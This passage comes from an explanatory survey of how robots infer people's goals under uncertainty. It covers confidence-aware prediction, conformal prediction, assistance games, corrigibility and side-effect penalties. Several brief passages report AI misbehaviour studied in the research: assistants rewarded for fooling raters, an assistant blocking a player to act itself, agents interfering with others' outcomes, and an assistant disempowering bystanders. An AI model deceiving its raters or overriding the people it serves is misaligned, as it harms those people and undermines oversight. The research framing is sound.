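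The 1 per cent limit also has to allow for the drone's own errors. Fisac and colleagues calculate in advance how far wind and momentum could push it off its planned route, and count a collision as possible anywhere within that distance. Their estimate for a whole flight is less cautious, because it uses only the risk at the most dangerous moment. Calculating the combined risk would take too long. If five moments each carried an independent risk of 0.9 per cent, the total would be about 4.4 per cent, but the estimate would be only 0.9 per cent. The real risks are not independent, so the error is usually smaller, and the drone keeps replanning as it flies. Still, the limit doesn't guarantee that 99 flights in 100 will be free of collisions.

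The method was tested on 48 recorded walks by 16 people in three situations. For each recording, the drone's flight was simulated with β inferred, with β fixed at 0.05 (low confidence) and with β fixed at 10 (high confidence).

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, inferring β almost always kept the drone at a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the person, and they also took longer to reach their destination.
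- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three versions kept a similar distance, but the drone arrived several seconds sooner when it inferred β.

Surprisingly, the low-confidence drone came closer to people than the one that inferred β. This may be because a very wide prediction spreads the probability so thinly that even places near the person fall below 1 per cent. If so, assuming that people are unpredictable isn't a safe default.

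The comparison tested only extreme fixed values, and a moderate one might have done better. It also used recorded walks, so nobody could react to the drone. And a low β doesn't show what is wrong with the model. The cause could be a spill, an unlisted goal or a person walking unsteadily, although it is sensible for the robot to be more careful in all three cases.

### What later work added

*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the method to several robots and several people. The calculation was slow because it had to cover every position each person might reach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead draws many random combinations of goal and β from the current belief and simulates a walk for each one in parallel on a graphics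 processor. This is about 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor and produces 125 predictions a second. The method still needs a list of goals, but in a real-world test the robot moved safely among several people.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to what people want a robot to do. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. None of its hypotheses explains the push, so β is low for all of them, and the robot can avoid drawing the wrong conclusion. They acknowledge that, as in the case of the glasses, the method can miss the problem. A robot may explain a wish missing from its model fairly well using the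 hypotheses it has, and treat the remaining difference as noise. This will happen more often with more flexible models.

Detecting a misfit also takes time. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) calculates the minimum time a robot would need to learn that a person's behaviour was outside its model. In a simulated bookshop with one modelled goal, the minimum was between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. A person could walk two to five steps in that time. The thesis also describes a more cautious prediction method, which uses the model of the person's goals only to rule out very unlikely movements and treats all the others as possible.

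Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It makes no assumption about why people move as they do, and instead measures how wrong a predictor has been in the past. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic procedure. With a target of 90 per cent and 99 recorded walks, it goes as follows:

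1. Run the predictor on walks that played no part in its training.
2. For each walk, find the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any moment.
3. Sort these 99 distances from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. Keep the robot at least that far from the predicted path, plus its usual safety margin.

If the next walk is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the smallest 90 is at least 90 per cent. For N recorded walks and an allowed failure rate α, the robot uses the distance in place (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. A failure rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 walks, and with exactly 99 the robot has to use the largest recorded error.

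This method works with any predictor, though a poor one produces a larger distance. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses it to predict body positions from camera images. *CRISP* (2026) covers all of a person's joints and all future time steps together, which matters when a hand could hit a robot arm at any moment. But the guarantee is an average over walks, so it could hold for 90 per cent of visitors and still fail every time for the one person who uses a walking frame.

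It also fails if people start to behave differently from those in the recordings. *CoCoNav* (2026) addresses this for robots in crowds by adjusting the distance continuously as errors occur. Under certain conditions this limits the long-run share of failures, but several can still happen in a row.

### One behaviour, many explanations

More recordings can improve a prediction, but they can't always show why a person did something. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They proved that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so the policy alone can't show what she wants.

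Suppose the woman always walks straight to the kettle. She may want the kettle and be good at getting what she wants, she may want to avoid it and be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite, or she may want nothing and walk there out of habit. All three explanations predict the same steps. The same ambiguity appears in the formula for noisy rationality, where the probability of an action depends on exp(β × Q), so reversing the sign of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged.

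Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A realistic account of a person has to describe both her wishes and her biases. An account on which she wants nothing only has to describe what she does, so it is at least as short. An account with the opposite wishes is about as short as the realistic one, since it only adds two minus signs. The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the realistic account is shortest, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

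They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, such as that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A kitchen robot's designer builds in such assumptions by choosing the list of goals and making β positive. The robot can therefore still try to infer whether someone wants tea despite the theorem, but testing it against behaviour alone can't show whether its assumptions are right. Testers also need evidence from outside the model, such as what people say they wanted.

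A more ordinary version of the problem arises when people have false beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people whose actions look poor because they misunderstand how something works. A driver who skids off an icy road probably expected the tyres to grip, but a program that assumes she knew about the ice could conclude that she wanted to leave the road. In their simulations, a standard method that assumed people had correct beliefs about the world learned the wrong rewards.

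*Where Do You Think You're Going?* also reports a test in which 12 people played a video game where they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. The program worked out what physics would have made their actions sensible, used it to infer where they were trying to go, and then chose controls that would take them there under the game's actual physics. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. Every player was trying to land between the flags, so a program that took the crashes as evidence of a different goal would have been wrong.

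Here too, several explanations can fit the same behaviour. A program that watches someone do a single task can explain everything she does by supposing she believes every action leads straight to her goal. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by observing people on several tasks whose goals are already known and assuming that their beliefs are fairly close to the truth. They usually found it too difficult to learn people's beliefs when the goals were also unknown. This suggests that the kitchen robot should watch the woman on mornings when she has said she is making tea. If she then walks to where the kettle used to be, the robot learns about her beliefs without having to guess her goal.

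### Whether a good short-term prediction is enough

Someone who builds robots could reply that none of this matters for avoiding collisions. A robot needs to know where the woman will be in the next second, and her safety doesn't depend on whether she is walking to the kettle out of love, hatred or habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument supports this reply, because they assume that the observer can already predict her behaviour perfectly and doesn't know only what she wants.

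Over a short enough time, a robot can avoid hitting someone without inferring their goals. A person walking at up to 1.5 metres a second can move at most 0.75 metres in half a second. A robot that can stop in that time only has to keep a gap larger than 0.75 metres plus its own stopping distance.

But the area she could reach grows quickly. After three seconds it extends 4.5 metres in every direction, enough to cover most kitchens. In one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot that planned for every possible movement had to leave the area. To do anything useful over several seconds, a robot has to treat some movements as more likely than others, and over that time the likely movements depend on where the person is going.

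Conformal prediction also fails when the person responds to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. Conformal prediction was supposed to keep 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths within the predicted region. When the system calibrated the region only once, the share fell to nearly zero. When it recalibrated after each change in the car's driving, the share was also near zero at first and recovered only once the driving settled.

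Their solution is to enlarge the region before each change in the car's driving, by the most that the pedestrian's path could shift in response. This kept the share at its target. The method assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a limited change in what the pedestrian does, which may not hold for someone at a kerb who is waiting for the car to slow down.

Leaving the predicted region doesn't always lead to a collision. In a second simulation, with drones trained to avoid each other, no collisions occurred under any of the methods. The car example still shows why two explanations that fit the past equally well can lead to different predictions. If the woman has stopped in the doorway, she may be waiting for the robot to pass or trying to remember what she came in for. If the robot then stops to let her through, she will probably walk if she was waiting, and stay where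 she is if she was trying to remember.

Finally, a robot can harm someone without touching her. Suppose it leaves the washing basket in front of the kettle. A perfect forecast of her movements would keep the robot from bumping into her, but it would predict only that she walks up to the basket, stops and leaves, and wouldn't show that she had wanted tea.

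## Deciding what to do while the goal is uncertain

After the woman's first step to the left, the robot with the washing can cross the room straight away, wait until she has passed, help her, ask where she is going, or do something that will make her goal clearer. The best choice depends on how likely each goal is and how bad each mistake would be.

### The kitchen decision

Suppose the robot loses 10 points if it blocks the place she wants to reach and 2 if it waits until she has gone (the numbers are invented). It can cross in front of the kettle, the sink or the fridge. The expected loss for each route is 10 times the probability that she wants to reach the place it blocks.

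| Option | Expected cost at β = 1 | Expected cost at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the kettle side | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Pass on the sink side | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Pass on the fridge side | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Wait | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The robot should pass on the fridge side if β = 1 and wait if β = 0.3, although the woman has taken the same step in both cases. The penalty is 2 points for waiting and 10 for blocking her, so the robot should cross only if some route has less than a 0.2 probability of blocking her. A designer who thought the two values of β equally likely could average over them. The expected penalty on the fridge side would then be about 1.7, which is less than the penalty for waiting, so the robot would go. If the penalty for blocking her were 30 points, perhaps because she was carrying a pan of boiling water, the limit would fall to 0.07 and the robot should wait at either value of β.

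The robot could also pause to watch her take one more step before deciding. At β = 1, this lowers the expected loss from 0.93 to 0.65, mainly because she steps right about one time in six, and the robot then waits instead of crossing in front of the fridge. The pause is worthwhile if the delay itself adds less than 0.28 points. At β = 0.3, the robot is less certain of her goal, but pausing saves only 0.10 points because each step is weaker evidence of that goal.

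A clear answer from the person would let the robot choose a route that doesn't block her. This saves 0.9 points at β = 1 and 2 points at β = 0.3, so the robot gains more from asking at the lower β. If the interruption takes 1 point from her, the robot should ask only at β = 0.3.

The same arithmetic applies to helping. Suppose switching the kettle on leaves her 3 points better off if she wants it on and 5 points worse off if she doesn't. The robot should then switch it on only if the probability that she wants it on is above 5/8, or about 0.63. That means it should act at β = 1, where the probability is 0.69, but not at β = 0.3, where it is 0.45.

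### Planning for one goal or for all of them

A simpler robot would pick the most likely goal and plan as if that goal were certain. After one step left, the most likely goal is the kettle at either value of β. The robot would then calculate a cost of zero for passing on either the sink side or the fridge side, so it would have no reason to prefer one. It would also never wait, however close the probabilities were.

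*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 simulated trials at a road junction. A robot car meets another car that is equally likely to go straight or turn left across its path. Each car plans its route on the assumption that the other is doing the same, so the researchers treat the encounter as a game and inferring the other driver's destination as an inverse game. They trained a neural network on 560 simulated encounters without labels for the drivers' destinations. The network learned a prior over destinations, and during a trial it could draw 1,000 samples from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds.

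The table gives the collision rates for four ways of planning when the other car turned left.

| What the robot plans for | Other car reaches the junction first | Robot reaches the junction first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most likely destination in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The destination that best fits the movement, with no prior | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A random destination from the prior, ignoring movement | 17.83% | 7.59% |

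The third planner did badly because turning left and going straight on look the same until the car reaches the junction. Without a prior, the program picks between them more or less arbitrarily. In one example it chose "straight on", and by the time the estimate changed, the robot had committed to crossing and couldn't avoid the other car.

The first two rows are the fairest test of planning with the whole posterior, because both planners use the same posterior. The percentages fit 129 trials in the first column and 580 in the second, so the planners would differ by only one collision in the first and eight in the second. Some of these "collisions" may also have been near misses, because the term means only that the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's destination. The study is therefore strong evidence against ignoring the prior, but only modest evidence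 for planning with the whole posterior. The planner that used the whole posterior was also slightly less efficient when the other car went straight on, because it was more cautious.

These results first appeared in a 2024 conference paper. The 2026 version adds camera images in which a car's colour stands in for a turn signal, with blue cars always turning left and red cars always going straight. Using the images lowered the collision rate from 1.57 per cent to zero when the other car turned left and the robot passed after it. A real turn signal would be less reliable, because drivers forget to use it.

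### Sharing control with a user

In shared autonomy, a machine combines a person's commands with its own help, so it can act on a guess without fully committing to it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, divide the job into three parts: inferring the goal, working out what the robot would do to reach it, and blending the two commands. The usual blend is

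movement = (1 − λ) × person's command + λ × robot's command

where λ is the robot's share of control. Suppose someone steers a robot arm to the left at 10 centimetres a second, while the robot's inferred goal is straight ahead and it would move there at the same speed. With λ = 0.28, the arm moves left at 7.2 and forward at 2.8 centimetres a second, so the person is still mostly in control. With λ = 0.74, it moves left at only 2.6 and forward at 7.4. If the robot has inferred the wrong goal, the person now has to fight it.

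One sensible rule is to let λ rise with confidence about the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* proves that, under certain assumptions, the best λ falls as the goal becomes more uncertain and rises as obstacles make mistakes more serious. Its system, BRACE, calculates λ from the probabilities of all the goals and the surroundings. In a test with 12 people steering a cursor past obstacles, λ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People reached the target in 98.3 per cent of trials with BRACE, 86.8 per cent when they set λ themselves, and 72.1 per cent without help. Their average time was 3.3 seconds with BRACE and 8.4 seconds without help.

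BRACE also trains inference and assistance together, so the results of the help adjust the inference. Most systems fit the inference first and then freeze it while they learn how to help. In a separate comparison, joint training raised the success rate from 81.5 per cent with frozen inference to 94.9 per cent, and cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds. The researchers had noticed that well-calibrated probabilities could still lead to help at the wrong moments. But training for useful help may spoil the calibration, so a designer who wants to use the probabilities for anything else, such as deciding whether to cross a room, should check the calibration again afterwards.

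A system can sometimes help before it is confident about a person's goal. The same paper shows that planning for the single most likely goal loses nothing if every goal calls for the same amount of help. For example, if a user might want any of three cups on one shelf, the arm can help her reach the shelf before it has inferred which cup she wants.

A user can correct a wrong guess more easily if she can tell what the guess is. Chen and colleagues let her feel it through the controls. When the robot's confidence is below a threshold, the resistance to her movement is

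resistance = d₁ − d₂ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between her movement and the direction of the inferred goal. The base resistance d₁ is fixed, and d₂ grows from zero to d₁ as confidence approaches the threshold. If d₁ is 1 and confidence is halfway there, the resistance is 0.5 towards the inferred goal and 1.5 directly away from it. Above the threshold, the robot actively pulls towards the goal. In user studies of everyday grasping tasks, Chen and colleagues found that this improved both performance and agreement between person and robot, compared with ordinary shared autonomy.

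But the pull can create the same kind of feedback loop as a person's glance at a moving robot. If the user follows the pull because resisting is tiring, a program that treats her movement as new evidence of her goal will become overconfident.

### Assistance games

The kitchen calculation considers one decision at a time. An assistance game extends it to a whole series of actions by a person and a machine. They share the same reward, but it depends on a goal that only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the aim as choosing the machine's policy to maximise

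E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ; g)]

where aₜ and mₜ are what the person and the machine do at step t, g is the person's goal, and the other symbols have their usual meanings. The machine's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on g.

This gives the machine a reason to gather information whenever a better estimate of g would change what it does. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI assistants on people's ratings of their answers. That method can reward an assistant for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant gets no reward for only seeming helpful.

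Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for every goal it might be serving. Earlier work mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct action on a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. Their program, AssistanceZero, works like this:

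1. A neural network takes in the game so far and predicts which type of block the player wants at each position.
2. The same network predicts the player's next action.
3. A search program uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, and chooses the assistant's next action.
4. After a batch of games, training adjusts the predictions to match the real goals and the player's real actions.

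A standard reinforcement-learning method had to learn prediction and action together from the reward alone, and it built at most 7 per cent of the house. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do very little. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. The researchers also tried rewarding the standard method only for the assistant's own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the player from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

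The assistant's performance also depends on the simulated player it trains with. Players trained purely to maximise reward built much faster than people do, and players that only imitated people built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a player that combined imitation with planning, based on just 18 recorded sessions with five people. Real participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. The assistant could learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

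This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully under great uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether such assistants ask good questions, because this one could only move around, place blocks and break them.

### When a person can't correct the robot

Even a robot that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with two shapes made of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

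Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the probability of A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top, which completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top would have ruled out A. Whenever the prior for A is below a third, nothing she can do will get her A, however rational the robot assumes she is.

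Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses her action partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she could make that obvious by putting her block on top, with no extra effort. If she puts it at the side, the robot therefore concludes that she wants A. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if each goal has its own signalling action and signalling takes the person no extra effort. The robot is then corrigible, meaning that the person can always steer it to the right goal, whatever its prior.

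The result comes from calculation, without human participants, and assumes that people are almost perfectly rational. With the new robot, someone who wants B and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wrong shape. If 80 per cent of people want B and nobody signals deliberately, the new robot gets 40 per cent of the shapes wrong, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary one. But once people learn how the new robot interprets their actions, everyone can get the shape they want. That may suit a regular user, but it doesn't suit the woman in the doorway, who may not have noticed the robot and isn't signalling anything.

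### When people react to the robot

Most of the estimates so far treat the robot as a spectator. But if the robot heads for the kettle, the woman may decide to get the milk first. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, therefore separate the goal a person has now from the goal she will end up with once she sees what the robot does:

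P(later goal | robot's goal) = Σ P(later goal | present goal, robot's goal) × P(present goal)

The sum is over her possible current goals, whose probabilities come from ordinary inverse planning. For the other term, the researchers assume that people prefer to keep the goal they already have, and prefer goals that are near them and far from the robot's goal. The robot can then compare how each of its options would affect her, and it normally chooses the one most likely to leave her goal unchanged. If her movements fit none of the goals well, it assumes that she hasn't decided, and tries to lead her to a goal that shortens the total distance the two of them travel.

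In the user study, 21 people controlled an on-screen figure and collected diamonds alongside three robots. One robot went to the nearest diamond. A second inferred which diamond the person wanted and went to the nearest of the others. The third used the new method.

| | Nearest diamond | Avoids the person's diamond | Predicts the person's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by the pair | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
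| Hesitation before each choice | 0.95 s | 1.2 s | 0.87 s |
| "I often changed which I picked" (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ranked first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The person and robot together collected the most when the robot ignored the person, probably because people could easily predict its movements and work around them. But people also reported changing their choices most often with that robot, and fewest ranked it first. A team can therefore score well even when the person is doing all the adapting.

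The study's safety figure also needs careful interpretation. Pandya and colleagues report that the interactions were safe 99.96 per cent of the time, based on 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps. Those steps add up to 63 minutes of play, so a collision happened about every five minutes.

Ignoring people's reactions can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose a robot has to cross a hallway with five people in it, and each person has an independent 20 per cent chance of walking into its path if they ignore it. The chance of a clear path is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A robot that accepts at most a 10 per cent risk will stay where it is, and if people keep coming it may never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. But people usually step round a robot that has started to cross. If that reduces each person's chance of getting in the way to 1 per cent, the path is clear about 95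 per cent of the time and the robot can cross.

The danger is that the robot may expect people to react when they haven't seen it. If one of the five is looking at a phone and has a 20 per cent chance of walking into the robot's path, the total risk rises to about 23 per cent. A safer robot would start slowly, check whether each person has reacted, and keep enough distance to stop for anyone who hasn't.

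### Prompting people to reveal their goals

A robot that can predict people's reactions can also use them to learn about their goals. The woman who has stopped in the doorway may be letting the robot pass, or she may have forgotten what she came in for. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and that when the robot moves back, she would walk on 90 per cent of the time if she was letting it pass and 20 per cent of the time if she had forgotten. If the robot moves back and she stays where she is, the probability that she has forgotten rises from 0.5 to 0.89. The robot gives up little by moving back, and it learns more than it would by watching her stand still.

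*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a planning method. The method looks for critical decision points, states where people with different goals would do different things next. To score a state, it measures how much the predicted next actions differ for every pair of goals and adds up the differences. A kitchen with all the ingredients for both a salad and a stew on the worktop scores highly, because the cook will next move towards the bowl or the pan, depending on the dish.

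The method was tested on a cooking task like BALI's, with 30 recipes known in advance. As in BALI, the robot looks ahead (here four moves) and prefers actions that suit many recipes, but it also tries to reach a decision point. It might fetch a spoon that both a parfait and oatmeal need, leaving the person to choose between sugar and salt. Simulated meals averaged 18.7 steps, with 0.70 unnecessary steps per meal.

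Three other methods led to values between 7.02 and 11.0. The best of them chose actions mainly for the information they would provide, and it often fetched something specific, such as an onion, that turned out to be useless. As with BALI, much of the benefit seems to come from choosing actions that suit several dishes. The method did worse when Ghose and colleagues removed either half of it.

They also tested it in hide-and-seek, where the other player doesn't want to reveal anything. The seeker robot lets the hider see it, which makes the hider flee towards a decision point. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. With real robots, this seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with about 51 for a seeker that only chased and 66 for one that explored at random.

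Prompting can spare people from answering questions, which Ghose and colleagues see as a burden when a task has many details. But people may not see why a robot is prompting them, as they would if it asked a question, so whether prompting is manipulative needs separate consideration. The results so far are also limited evidence about ordinary people, because in every test the person was either a simulation or one of the researchers, the robot had a complete list of possible goals, and nobody changed their mind partway through. For example, a real cook who watches the robot fetch a spoon might just wait to see what it does next.

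## Keeping other people's goals achievable

In the kitchen decision, the robot lost a fixed 10 points for blocking the place the woman wanted to reach. But a robot can also make a goal only slightly harder to reach, make one goal easier and another harder, or leave something in the way that causes trouble only after the robot has gone. A designer can cover all these cases by making other people's goals part of the robot's own reward. For each candidate goal, the reward needs the probability that the person has that goal and a measure of how well placed they are to reach it. Inverse planning already computes both.

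### Three ways to count someone else's goals

In the study by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent that finishes its task in state s′ receives

reward on finishing = α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor and F(s′) is what the final state is worth to other people. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is 0 and its own task if α₁ is 0.

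F has three versions. In the kitchen example, V is the value of a state to someone with a particular goal, and P(V) is the posterior probability of that goal.

- Expected value: F = Σ P(V) × V(s′)
- Worst case: F = the lowest V(s′) among the goals with a probability above zero
- Loss-only: F = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state at the start

The loss-only rule caps each value at its starting level, so the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

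Suppose a chair stands between the woman and the kettle, and the robot can save itself a step by pushing the chair in front of the fridge. Before the move, her state is worth 10 points whichever goal she has. Afterwards, her state is worth 12 if she wants the kettle, because she no longer has to walk round the chair, but only 4 if she wants the fridge. The posteriors over her goals are still those from her first step to the left.

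| | Kettle (0.69) | Sink (0.22) | Fridge (0.09) | Expected value | Worst case | Loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10.84 | 4 | 9.46 |

Under the expected-value rule, the robot should move the chair, because the expected gain (0.69 × 2 = 1.38) is larger than the expected loss (0.09 × 6 = 0.54). The loss-only rule leaves out the gain and counts only the expected loss of 0.54. The worst-case rule counts the full fall from 10 to 4, regardless of its probability.

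The robot's choice also depends on α₂, the weight it gives to other people's goals. If the saved step is worth 1 point, α₁ is 1 and there is no discounting, a loss-only robot will leave the chair alone only if α₂ is above 1/0.54, or about 1.9, while a worst-case robot will do so if α₂ is above 1/6, or about 0.17.

The rules also differ in how much they use the estimate of her goal. At β = 0.3, the same step to the left gives the kettle a probability of 0.45 and the fridge 0.25, so moving the chair lowers the expected value by about 0.6 and the expected-value robot should leave it alone. If she takes a second step left at β = 1, the loss-only penalty falls to about 0.1. The worst-case penalty stays at 6 in every case, because noisy rationality never gives any goal a probability of exactly zero. Watching her therefore gives a worst-case robot no useful information. That may suit a designer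 who distrusts the posterior, but one very unlikely goal on the list can then determine everything the robot does.

Even the loss-only rule lets a robot avoid a penalty for doing harm if it makes up for it. If the robot spills some of the milk and then fills the kettle, a person who wants tea may be as able to make it as before. In that case the rule does not penalise the robot, even though she might still mind about the milk.

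### What the considerate agents did

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated workshop where agents collect wood and a hammer and build a box in a locked factory with only one key. An agent loses a point for every step it takes, and if it leaves with the key, the next agent can't do the job.

In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time. The considerate agent received a share of the other's expected reward at every step instead of at the end. The table shows the reward each agent earned as α₂ rose, with α₁ fixed at 1.

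| α₂ | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key once it values the other's points at more than a ninetieth of its own. If it values the other's points more than its own, it waits for the other agent to use the key first. It then loses 8 points and the other gains 8, so their combined score doesn't change.

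When the agents worked one after the other, caring more about others could lower the total reward. At high values of α₂, the first agent carried extra wood to the factory for the next one, which reduced its own reward by more than it raised the next agent's. The total was highest at a middle value of α₂. Most of the benefit to others may therefore come from small helpful acts, at least in a workshop where one forgotten key can badly set back another agent.

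Another simulation compared the three rules by having several agents take turns playing with a doll, with the first agent deciding where to leave it. With the expected-value rule, the agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case rule, it reduced the distance to the doll for whoever was furthest away. With the loss-only rule, it put the doll back where it had found it, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

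These results show that the reward produces considerate behaviour when the experimenters tell the agent what others might value, but they don't show how well it works when the agent has to estimate this from a few observed steps. The basic version also assumes that the agent finishes before anyone else acts, which roughly fits a household robot that works while everyone is out. This version can give an agent a reason never to finish if the final state is bad for others and finishing triggers the penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step reduces the agent's total reward, future rewards aren't discounted and it is always possible to finish.

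### Choosing a baseline

The loss-only rule compares the final state with the starting state, so the robot can do better by resisting changes that other people make, a problem that Amodei and colleagues described. For example, it could avoid a penalty by hiding the last of the milk from the woman, so that some is left for the next person who wants tea.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent gets extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, where each task is to reach a particular state. In the paper's test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once he eats it, no future task involving the sushi is possible, so an agent with this reward takes it off the belt. The paper calls the incentive to do this an interference incentive.

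Like Amodei and colleagues, they turn to a comparison with a baseline, the state that doing nothing or some other default policy would have produced. In a world without chance, a future task then counts for

min(V(s), V(s_baseline))

The customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. In the simulations, the agent without a baseline interfered in every episode and the agent with one never did. When a small neural network estimated the values, as would be necessary in a larger world, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. It made no difference to how often the agents broke a vase or pushed a box into a corner.

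"Doing nothing" can begin at the start of the task or at the present moment. In another of their examples, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If doing nothing begins at the present moment, the vase will break by default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Beginning at the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase is safe if the door is never opened. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this option.

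A robot that has put its basket in front of the kettle should compare the room with how it would be if the robot had never entered. Otherwise, it will soon treat the blocked kettle as normal. This comparison gets harder with time, because the robot has to work out what the woman would have done in its absence. After ten minutes, she might have made tea, sat down and left. The proof that a baseline removes incentives to interfere covers only environments without randomness. Krakovna and colleagues also leave the choice of default policy to others.

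Their method measures the agent's own ability to do future tasks. If a robot arm could reach over the basket, the method would count the kettle as accessible even if the woman couldn't get to it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this by using values that can belong to people whose abilities differ from the robot's.

### When helping one person costs another

So far the robot has had its own job to do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows how an assistant whose job is to help a user can harm a bystander. For example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, and the assistant treats their difficulty as part of the environment.

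They measure the harm through empowerment, which is how much a person's own actions influence what happens next:

E(s) = I(A; S_H | s)

A is what the woman does over the next H steps, S_H is the state after those steps, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing A reveals about S_H. Suppose she is equally likely to step left, straight on or right, and each step takes her to a different place. Her empowerment over one step is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If an obstacle makes left and straight on lead to the same place, her empowerment falls to 0.92 bits. If she can't move at all, it is zero. None of these figures depends on where she wants to go.

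The study adds up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, and calls the total J. Disempowerment is then

D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The reference assistant acts at random.

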